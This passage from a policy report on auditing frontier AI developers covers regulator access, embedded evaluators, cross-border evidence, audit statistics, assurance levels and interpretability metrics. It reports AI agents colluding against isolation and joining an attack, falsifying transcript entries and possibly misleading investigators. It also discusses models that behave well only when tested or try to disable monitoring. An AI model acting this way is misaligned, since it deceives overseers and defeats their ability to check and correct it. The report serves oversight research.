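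The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, allows that access to include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. The access can equal or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, so a provider could not comply by offering an interface too slow for testing. It can also order the provider to disable logging that would record the evaluators' work, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions.

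All of this concerns the model. The Commission has no express power under the two articles or the regulation to interview employees, and it would have to request most internal documents under Article 91.

The Commission normally chooses independent experts through an open call, which can also produce a standing list for later evaluations. It may instead appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's procurement rules. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert had a contract with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the Commission would have trouble finding anyone, because the evaluators who know frontier developers best usually gained that knowledge under contract with them. A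 provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it cannot choose one.

Experts must maintain security procedures and keep what they see confidential. If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require companies to mark the business secrets in their documents, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If a company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. The provider under investigation receives the documents cited in the preliminary findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom the provider names in advance can normally see the whole unredacted file, sometimes only on the Commission's premises. They may use what they find only in those proceedings or in related cases under the AI Act, so they could not reuse it to defend the same company in Illinois.

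### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work within the company for weeks or months. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such evaluators. Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and he promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

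OpenAI had already tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the devices the researchers used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

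Anthropic announced its terms with the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them. The company also plans two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

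OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
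| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may speak to |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
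| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms show how such limits affect a finding. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. An auditor could work within these rules, but a reader would need to check every conclusion for missing information.

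Critics say that the November agreements fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, similarly criticizes OpenAI's control over whom evaluators may meet. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

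None of the four studies is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out, and that is the central question of an audit under the Illinois law. The studies could still produce better evidence about the models than a short test before release.

The AI Office may help settle what counts as embedded. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November for an online workshop in January 2027, defines the term as employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. OpenAI's pilots would probably not meet that definition, while Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer. The Office asks experts what access should cover, how long it should last and who should resolve disputes about scope. It also asks when a provider may redact or delay a report, and how evaluators whose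 work is mostly confidential can prove their experience.

### Whether staff can speak to evaluators

OpenAI's October dismissals of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, matter to auditors because they learn little from interviews if employees are afraid to talk. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face inquiry. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him orally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any.

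Wang's case is different. She told The Wall Street Journal (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*) that OpenAI's stated reason was her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access and had opened one sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The company also says that the breach of trust went beyond what they described in their open letter, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspected that information about the design of its models had been leaked to Ryan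 Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired for the Hugging Face inquiry. Its investigators found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, which OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI says this was not the sole reason for the dismissals. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

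OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't check either account. In both accounts, the company and the employee who dealt most with the evaluators disagreed about how he was allowed to talk to them. Korbak wants developers to write clear rules. These could name the approved channels and forbidden subjects, and promise that nobody will lose their job for answering an evaluator honestly while following the rules. OpenAI's November terms provide a channel but let the company choose who may use it.

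California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators among those recipients.

### What evidence may cross a border

An auditor who has seen the evidence may still be unable to take it abroad. A developer's architecture and training methods are usually trade secrets, which the law protects only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Sharing them with an auditor under a confidentiality agreement does not end that protection, but publishing them abroad could. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets when confidentially reporting a suspected violation to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. It doesn't mention foreign regulators, so an engineer in California who sent trade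 secrets to the EU's AI Office on her own initiative might not have that immunity. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only if the two have a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

User logs often contain personal data. If an auditor in Chicago wants logs from a French developer, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for the transfer, such as a Commission decision that the recipient's country protects data adequately, or standard contractual clauses. Reading the logs remotely from Chicago also counts as a transfer. An order from an American authority is not enough by itself, because Article 48 recognises such orders only under an international agreement. Another legal basis may still allow the transfer. Properly anonymised data fall outside these rules, but removing names from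 a conversation doesn't make it anonymous if the user described her job, town and illness.

Export controls could apply to the weights. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Older controls still matter, especially for tests of a model's weapons knowledge whose questions and answers contain controlled technical information. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States generally counts as an export to that person's country, so an audit by a Norwegian in San Francisco could require a licence.

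Classified findings are even harder to share. If a government tests a model against secret information about nuclear weapons, anyone who reads the evidence needs a security clearance and a reason to see it. Foreign auditors will rarely have either, and the government might release only a one-line result.

China restricts the export of evidence according to its content and its recipient. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The AI Office would probably count as a law-enforcement body when it investigates a violation. If it demanded training records from a developer in Hangzhou and Chinese officials did not approve the transfer, the developer would have to break either European or Chinese law. Sending data to a private auditor abroad can avoid Article 36, but other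 rules apply. Under provisions issued in 2024, exporting sensitive personal information about 10,000 or more people in a year requires a government security assessment, as does any export of what the authorities class as "important data".

### Ways to examine evidence without exporting it

A developer can let auditors work in a secure room, as OpenAI did in its summer pilot. The weights and logs stay in the building, which largely addresses the risk of theft and makes it easier to comply with many data-transfer rules. Clearance requirements and the export rule on foreign nationals can still keep some auditors out.

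Secure rooms limit rigour most when visits are short. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers on the Hugging Face inquiry had six days on site, which is at most 18 person-days, or less than four person-weeks. The American accounting inspectors who went to Hong Kong in 2022 spent roughly 34 person-weeks on each audit they examined. The tasks were different, but the comparison gives some idea of how long a thorough inspection can take. The Hugging Face researchers had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI summaries for evidence too sensitive to share directly, but the Hugging Face inquiry's experience is a reason to let a person check a sample of the originals.

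With remote queries, an auditor abroad sends a program to the developer, which runs it on the protected data or model and returns only the result. Casper and colleagues proposed a similar interface for white-box tests, which would let auditors run calculations on a model's internals without downloading the weights. Remote queries suit questions an auditor can state in advance, such as how often a model refuses a class of requests. They work poorly for exploration, because an auditor who cannot browse the logs may never learn what to ask. The developer may also see the queries and work out what the auditor suspects. Someone must prove that the program ran on the right model, which may require secure hardware.

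Privacy protections can hide rare events. Suppose a query counts the conversations in which a model tried to disable its monitoring, and the system adds random noise to the count so that nobody can identify a user. If the system uses Laplace noise, a common method, with a privacy setting of ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is √2 ÷ 0.1, or about 14 conversations. The auditor could not distinguish a true count of three from zero, even though three such attempts might be the most important finding of the audit.

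The remaining option is a local auditor who examines everything and sends only the findings abroad. This may be the only workable choice for classified tests and for some evidence in China, although a finding can itself contain restricted information. The foreign regulator could ask a second local team to repeat part of the work as a check, but a small sample may miss serious errors. If the first auditor made serious errors in five of 200 files and the second team rechecks 20 at random, it has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of them.

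A secure room is the best starting point for most evidence about frontier models, preferably with the foreign regulator's own staff working beside the local auditor. Remote queries can then supply statistics from logs that those staff are not allowed to read. The regulator should accept the auditor's findings without the underlying evidence only when the law bars it from seeing that evidence, and should require the auditor to preserve the evidence in case a later agreement lets someone else examine it.

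## The evidence needed for a finding of compliance

To reach a finding, an auditor needs access to evidence and an argument that connects the evidence to a criterion. The auditor turns the criterion into a claim about what happened, then works out what evidence would support or refute it. Refuting evidence is easy to neglect because a developer preparing for an audit will naturally collect evidence that helps its case.

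### From a criterion to a claim

Under California's SB 53, the commitments in a developer's published framework are legally binding, as METR explains, so an auditor can use them as criteria. To check a claim such as "the developer followed its safety framework before release", the auditor first has to establish which document the claim refers to, because a release could comply with one of the developer's documents and breach another. Anthropic, for example, publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and also has an older, voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The voluntary policy may meet some legal requirements, but Anthropic did not design it to cover all of them.

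An auditor also needs the release date, because it determines which version of the policy applies. Anthropic's web page on the voluntary policy (2026) lists four versions that took effect between 24 February and 26 May of that year. An auditor would use version 3.1 for a release on 28 April and version 3.2 for one on 30 April.

Even the right version of a developer's safety framework can be open to dispute. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated its cybersecurity capability as "High" as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking its own framework by releasing the model without required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied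 that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had found no such ability in testing. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

The evidence an auditor needs depends on how the framework is read. If High cybersecurity capability alone triggers the safeguards, the auditor needs to know whether OpenAI had them running at release. If the model must also be able to work independently for long periods, the auditor has to examine OpenAI's tests of that ability, which the company admits are proxies because it has no definitive test. A clarification published with the model is weak evidence of what the framework required beforehand. Drafts and emails from when staff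 wrote the framework would be better. If those did not settle the question, the auditor should report the result under both readings. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use.

Once the wording is clear, the auditor can divide the claim into narrower ones. Suppose a developer released a model on 12 May, and its framework required a biological-weapons test, a review by a safety committee and filters on dangerous answers:

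| Narrower claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ran the whole test on the model that customers received | Raw answers and logs with the same model identifier as the release record | Missing questions, or a test of an earlier checkpoint |
| The test tried hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities | Test instructions; a similar score when the auditor repeats the test | A much higher score when the auditor uses ordinary techniques |
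| The committee considered the results before approving the release | Papers, minutes and approval dated before 12 May; members' recollections | Members who never saw the results, or an approval dated 13 May |
| The filters worked from the first day | Records from the live service; attempts to get past the filters | A period when the filters were off |
| Nobody waived a requirement | A complete register of exceptions | An email that allowed the team to skip a step |

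An approval dated 13 May would refute the claim about the committee, even if the developer had carefully documented its other releases. An auditor should therefore ask early for failed test runs, overruled objections and exceptions to policy, since the developer is unlikely to volunteer them.

### How each kind of evidence can mislead

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts an auditor's sources into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as approval emails and internal reports, show how it carries out its policies. Operational sources include interviews and direct observation of staff at work, and technical sources include test results and system logs. Homewood and colleagues warn that structural sources alone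 provide limited assurance that the company complied.

For the 12 May release, the auditor would need the framework in force that day, the test plan, the committee's papers and minutes, and the release approval. Someone may have written or edited these documents after the event, so the auditor should compare them with file histories and emails from the time. Minutes can also be accurate but misleading, for example if they record that the committee "reviewed the results" when its members had received only a one-page summary that left out the worst results.

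Logs are harder to revise afterwards, but they contain only what engineers configured the system to record. A gap in a filter's log might mean that the filter was off, or only that logging was off. Clocks on different machines can be out of sync, which matters if a test finished only an hour before a release. Anyone with administrator rights may also be able to change the entries.

Test records should include every question, answer and score, along with the exact version of the model, because a developer could keep only the best of several runs or make too little effort to bring out the model's abilities. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy in October 2024, it found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that the tests had substantially underestimated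 the model's abilities, but an auditor who checked only dates and scores would not have noticed the missing techniques.

The auditor should also interview the engineers who ran the test, the committee members and whoever approved the release. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons employees might hold back, including fear of retaliation, a financial interest in the release and uncertainty about their confidentiality agreements. They suggest private, credibly anonymous interviews, though anonymity is hard to provide if only two engineers ran the test.

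Repeating a test can show whether the developer reported the score correctly. The Frontier Model Forum explains that assessors usually repeat only selected results, such as those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, because repeating everything is expensive. Assessors may need a nearly identical model, the original instructions and the scoring rules, and even then scores will vary somewhat between runs. Repetition can also reproduce a flaw in the test. If the questions measure textbook biology rather than the ability to make a weapon, the second score will be no better than the first as evidence of that ability.

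Financial auditors check that their evidence is relevant, meaning that it bears on the particular claim, and sufficient, meaning that there is enough of it to support the intended level of assurance. If the claim is that the committee saw the test results before it voted, ten thousand test answers are irrelevant. An email that sent the results to every member on 10 May is relevant but insufficient, because perhaps nobody opened it. Minutes of a discussion about particular scores would help show that members had seen the results. Independent sources matter more than volume. A slide, a report and a press release that all take their figures from the same spreadsheet count as one source.

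Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference if a developer refuses access without an adequate reason, and they cite accounting standards as precedents. Under those standards, an accountant who cannot obtain enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. An AI auditor should usually do the same, because a refusal leaves compliance unproven but does not show that the developer broke its framework.

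### Testing a control on one day and over a year

A control is a policy, procedure or technical measure that changes a risk. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company translate its framework into objectives and attach several controls to each, so that a reviewer can test a random selection. In their example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The controls include assigning two employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each control as implemented or not.

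A "yes" to an audit question may show only that a control exists. For example, a company could assign two monitors to a safety case that they never open. To find out whether the control worked, the reviewer would need to see what the monitors noticed during the year and what the company changed as a result. Security auditors already make this distinction. A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

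A system for monitoring AI agents can be in place but disconnected. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from state attorneys general, quotes a press report that earlier tests of OpenAI's models had revealed disconnected monitoring systems. If the report is accurate, an auditor who confirmed only that OpenAI had a monitoring system would have missed the disconnection.

Even a test that covers a whole year can miss a short failure. Suppose a monitor that should run every day was off for five days in March. If the auditor checks the records for 40 randomly chosen days out of 365, there is a 56% chance that the sample includes none of the five. A script that searches the full year's log for gaps would probably cost less and would find the outage, as long as the log is accurate. The auditor could also introduce harmless test events and count how many the monitor catches,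 because a monitor can run all year without detecting anything useful.

Sampling is more useful when a person has to judge each item, for instance to decide whether staff responded sensibly to an alert. When events are infrequent, as major model releases are, the auditor can examine every one.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure can prove

Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 dangerous requests to a model and its safeguards block every one. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

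(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately 3/n. For 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000 requests. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

A bound of 0.1% would allow 1,000 failures if users sent a million such requests in a year. The auditor would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

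The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. An auditor could reach 3,000 trials by asking 30 questions 100 times each, but the repetitions would reveal little about other questions. If the model always responded to a given question the same way, the auditor would have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 9.5%.

Random sampling can also miss rare failures. Suppose the safeguards fail only when a request mixes two particular languages, which happens once in every 100,000 requests. A random sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including such a request. The 0.1% bound would be correct for requests in general, but an attacker who discovered the weakness could exploit it every time. If one success could lead to a catastrophe, the average failure rate is the wrong measure, and the auditor should also have skilled people search for weaknesses.

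The rule fails completely if a model recognises tests and behaves well only during them. Its failure rate in the audit then cannot be used to estimate its failure rate in use, and three million trials would be no better than 3,000. Measurements of the model's internals might help to detect this behaviour. Employees can create the same problem by correcting the files they expect an auditor to choose. The auditor should therefore select files without warning, from a list it has checked for completeness.

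### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has examined and how much the conclusion depends on trusting the company.

| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | One AI system and the decisions related to it | Several versions through an API, with filters on or off; limited internal information | A few weeks to a few months | Cannot detect intentional concealment; relies heavily on the company's statements |
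| AAL-2: moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices | Gray-box access, unredacted safety cases, samples of logs, and staff from several departments | Months at least | Can find negligence and selective reporting, but assumes no active deception |
| AAL-3: high | All company activities | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any process, continuous monitoring | Several years | Can detect most concealment, but not sophisticated tampering with the monitoring itself |
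| AAL-4: very high | All systems, computing hardware and governance | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Continuous | Can detect deliberate deception by a well-resourced company, apart from entirely new methods |

AAL-1 would not be enough for the claim about the 12 May release, because an auditor at that level cannot detect gaps between the company's documents and its practice. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, examines release checklists and decision records, and interviews staff. A sample conclusion for this level, that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", is almost the same as the claim about the 12 May release. An auditor in Illinois would probably need to do most of the AAL-2 work before reporting that a developer had substantially complied, although Illinois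 law does not mention these levels.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-1 achievable at the time and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in protecting intellectual property. They described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible with existing methods. They thought that with enough investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were uncertain about both dates.

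They estimate, also with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even that would be a small expense for a company with revenue in the billions, so a shortage of qualified auditors and workable methods is probably a bigger obstacle than price.

Higher levels are also meant to prevent "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a conclusion about the whole company from a part of it. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm as part of a system that links many steps. A company might also protect its public API well but store the model's weights less securely, and anyone who stole the weights would bypass the API's safeguards.

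One weakness of the scale is that each level combines scope, access and duration, which can vary independently. An auditor might have excellent access for only a week, or spend a year on one narrow question. A regulator abroad should therefore ask for an audit's scope, access and duration as well as its level.

### Compliance reviews and internal audits

Homewood and colleagues propose that developers voluntarily hire outsiders to check whether the developers follow their own frameworks. They call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which would assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

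They describe three versions of the review. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm examines structural sources and compares them directly with the framework. The company announces that the review took place, and no release has to wait for the result. The more ambitious version adds an evaluation firm, procedural documents, interviews and a short list of controls. The comprehensive version adds experts in relevant fields, along with operational and technical sources. In the second and third versions, the review takes place every year, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

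The minimalist version would provide little evidence about the 12 May release. Board minutes might confirm that a safety committee exists, but they probably wouldn't show which model the engineers tested. The more ambitious version could establish when the committee gave its approval. Only the comprehensive version includes the test results and system logs needed to check whether the engineers tested the model that was released.

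Homewood and colleagues also suggest grading the maturity of processes from level 1 ("reactive") to level 5 ("optimized"). Companies often aim for level 3, at which they fully define a process and carry it out consistently. Maturity grades suit continuing work, such as forecasting when models will reach dangerous capabilities. They are less useful for assessing a particular release, because staff can skip a step or complete every step at any level of maturity.

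Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Those reviewers could find that Anthropic had underestimated a danger without checking whether its staff followed every step of the policy.

Developers can also create an internal audit function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends that this function report directly to the board and, ideally, have unrestricted access to company information. The paper favours an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. The EU Code of Practice already requires signatories to assign responsibility for providing the board, or an equivalent body, with assurance about how the company manages systemic risk.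 The internal teams promised under the White House Accord could do similar work.

Gomez and colleagues divide internal audits into three levels: the model, surrounding systems such as access controls and monitoring, and governance. Findings about the model become outdated fastest because attackers find new ways around its safeguards, while findings about governance last longest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. A company that released models at that pace could have three major releases between annual audits, so it would make sense to check the model at each release and governance once a year.

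An external auditor could use the internal auditors' work after checking a sample of it. Internal auditors can follow a problem throughout the year, but senior managers may influence their careers, so the external auditor should ask whether the board received the internal auditors' reports unedited.

The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for developers, sees outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work and corporate governance, not a replacement. Outside assessors can repeat tests, but they can also examine whether a test measures the right thing or whether the developer's conclusion follows from the evidence. For the 12 May release, such a review might find that the committee drew an unjustified conclusion from good test results.

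In the Forum's account, developers also decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply. In a compliance audit, this would let a developer keep the auditor away from its weakest evidence, though it may be reasonable when the developer wants technical advice.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows in unusual detail what outsiders can learn from a developer's records, although it was not a compliance audit. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the July incident, including which models took part, what instructions they received, the order of events and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions.

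The investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but they could request more data.

Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from an OpenAI search for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the search's limitations, OpenAI invited the team back and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The team then chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. (By the 3/n rule, finding all 100 would put the missing share below about 3%.)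 But many transcripts were incomplete, so the team estimated it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

This was enough to establish that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

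The records were partly unreliable because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR also thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the message records, but could not rule that out either.

The AI agents that did much of the analysis added to the uncertainty. One omitted a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, so METR could not rule out that they had deliberately misled it. In six days, the team used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, an amount within the estimated price range for an entire AAL-1 audit.

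OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report, but METR stated that no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. Because of this disclosure, readers know about the influence, but they cannot tell how much it changed the report.

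The investigation's biggest limitation for a compliance audit is that it did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR could therefore establish that a serious incident had occurred, but not whether OpenAI had broken a commitment in its safety framework. To decide that, an auditor would need to know which safeguards the framework required in July, whether they were running and how staff responded to any alerts. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident, including its causes in training and whether the planned remedies would work, could take weeks or months.

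## Interpretability metrics and how they are calculated

A developer's records can show that staff tested a model, but not why the model answered as it did. Interpretability metrics measure numerically how well someone can explain a model's answers, or how well a detector that relies on the model's internal workings performs.

The most specific legal duties to explain AI are in the EU AI Act, and they apply to high-risk systems such as credit-scoring and hiring tools. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes three layers of these duties. Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to document the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability. Articles 13 and 14 require instructions that help the organisation using the system to interpret its outputs and oversee it. Article 86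 entitles people affected by certain decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A frontier developer has the provider's duties only if it supplies a high-risk system itself, but a company that builds such a system on the developer's model will probably ask the developer for information.

None of these articles names an interpretability metric or sets a threshold for one, and no law or code for frontier models appears to do so either. In *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) found that most regulatory documents do not specify how to evaluate explainability, which metrics to use or how to report the results. The paper still calls the AI Act "proposed" a year after the EU adopted it, but this finding does not seem out of date. An auditor who uses an interpretability metric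 therefore has to choose the formula and the pass mark, and should disclose both.

| Metric | What the auditor needs | Result | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The system's inputs and outputs | Each input's contribution to one decision | Did the applicant's postcode affect this refusal? |
| Circuit faithfulness | White-box access and a set of similar tasks | Usually between 0 and 1 | Does the developer's account of how the model does this task explain most of its behaviour? |
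| Reconstruction error and sparsity | Activations | Share of activity left unexplained; number of features in use | How much could a search for dangerous features have missed? |
| Probe detection rate | Activations and labelled examples | Percentage detected at a fixed rate of false alarms | Which answers in these logs may be deceptive? |
| Effect of altering a feature | The ability to change activations | Change in behaviour | Does the model behave well only because it recognises a test? |
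| Gain in prediction | Explanations and human volunteers | Percentage points | Can the people overseeing the system anticipate its mistakes? |
| Monitorability | Written reasoning and known outcomes | Between 0 and 1 | Would someone reading the model's reasoning notice misconduct? |

### Attribution scores for a single decision

Feature attribution measures how much each input contributed to a model's decision. The best-known method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which economists devised to share out the gains from cooperation. Suppose a bank's model gives the average applicant 40 points out of 100. One applicant would score 60 based on her income alone, 30 based on her debts alone, and 45 based on both. SHAP averages each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Her income adds 20 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 17.5. Her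 debts subtract 10 points if they come first and 15 if they come second, so their value is −12.5. The two values add up to 5, the difference between her score and the average.

The contribution of her income depends on when the model learns it. If it learns her income first, the score rises by 20 points, from 40 to 60. If it learns her debts first, her income raises the score by 15 points, from 30 to 45. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

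- income: (20 + 15) ÷ 2 = +17.5
- debts: (−10 − 15) ÷ 2 = −12.5

The two values add up to 5, the difference between her score and the average. With dozens of inputs there are too many orders to try, so the software often estimates the values. The values also depend on the comparison group. If the bank compared her with other homeowners instead of all applicants, her income might contribute much less.

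LIME, another common method, makes random changes to the applicant's data and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. Two runs can give noticeably different explanations of the same decision. Counterfactual methods such as DiCE look for a small change that would have reversed the decision, for instance €200 less in monthly debt payments. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal may find this more useful than a list of contributions.

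An auditor can test an attribution by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) proposes two measures for parts of a model: the correlation between the attributed and actual effects, and the average difference between them. Both also work for inputs. Suppose a method attributes effects of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the postcode in three decisions, but replacing the postcode changes the output by only 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05. The correlation is 1 even though the method doubled every effect, while the average difference of 0.25 shows the error.

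### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues scored SHAP, LIME, DiCE and seven other methods against the Act's explanation duties. They rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties and grouped these under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Stability, for example, means similar cases receive similar explanations, and sparsity means an explanation uses few factors.

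A legal expert among the authors worked out which properties each article requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The score for each group of properties is a weighted average:

group score = Σ(weight × rating ÷ 5) ÷ Σ weight

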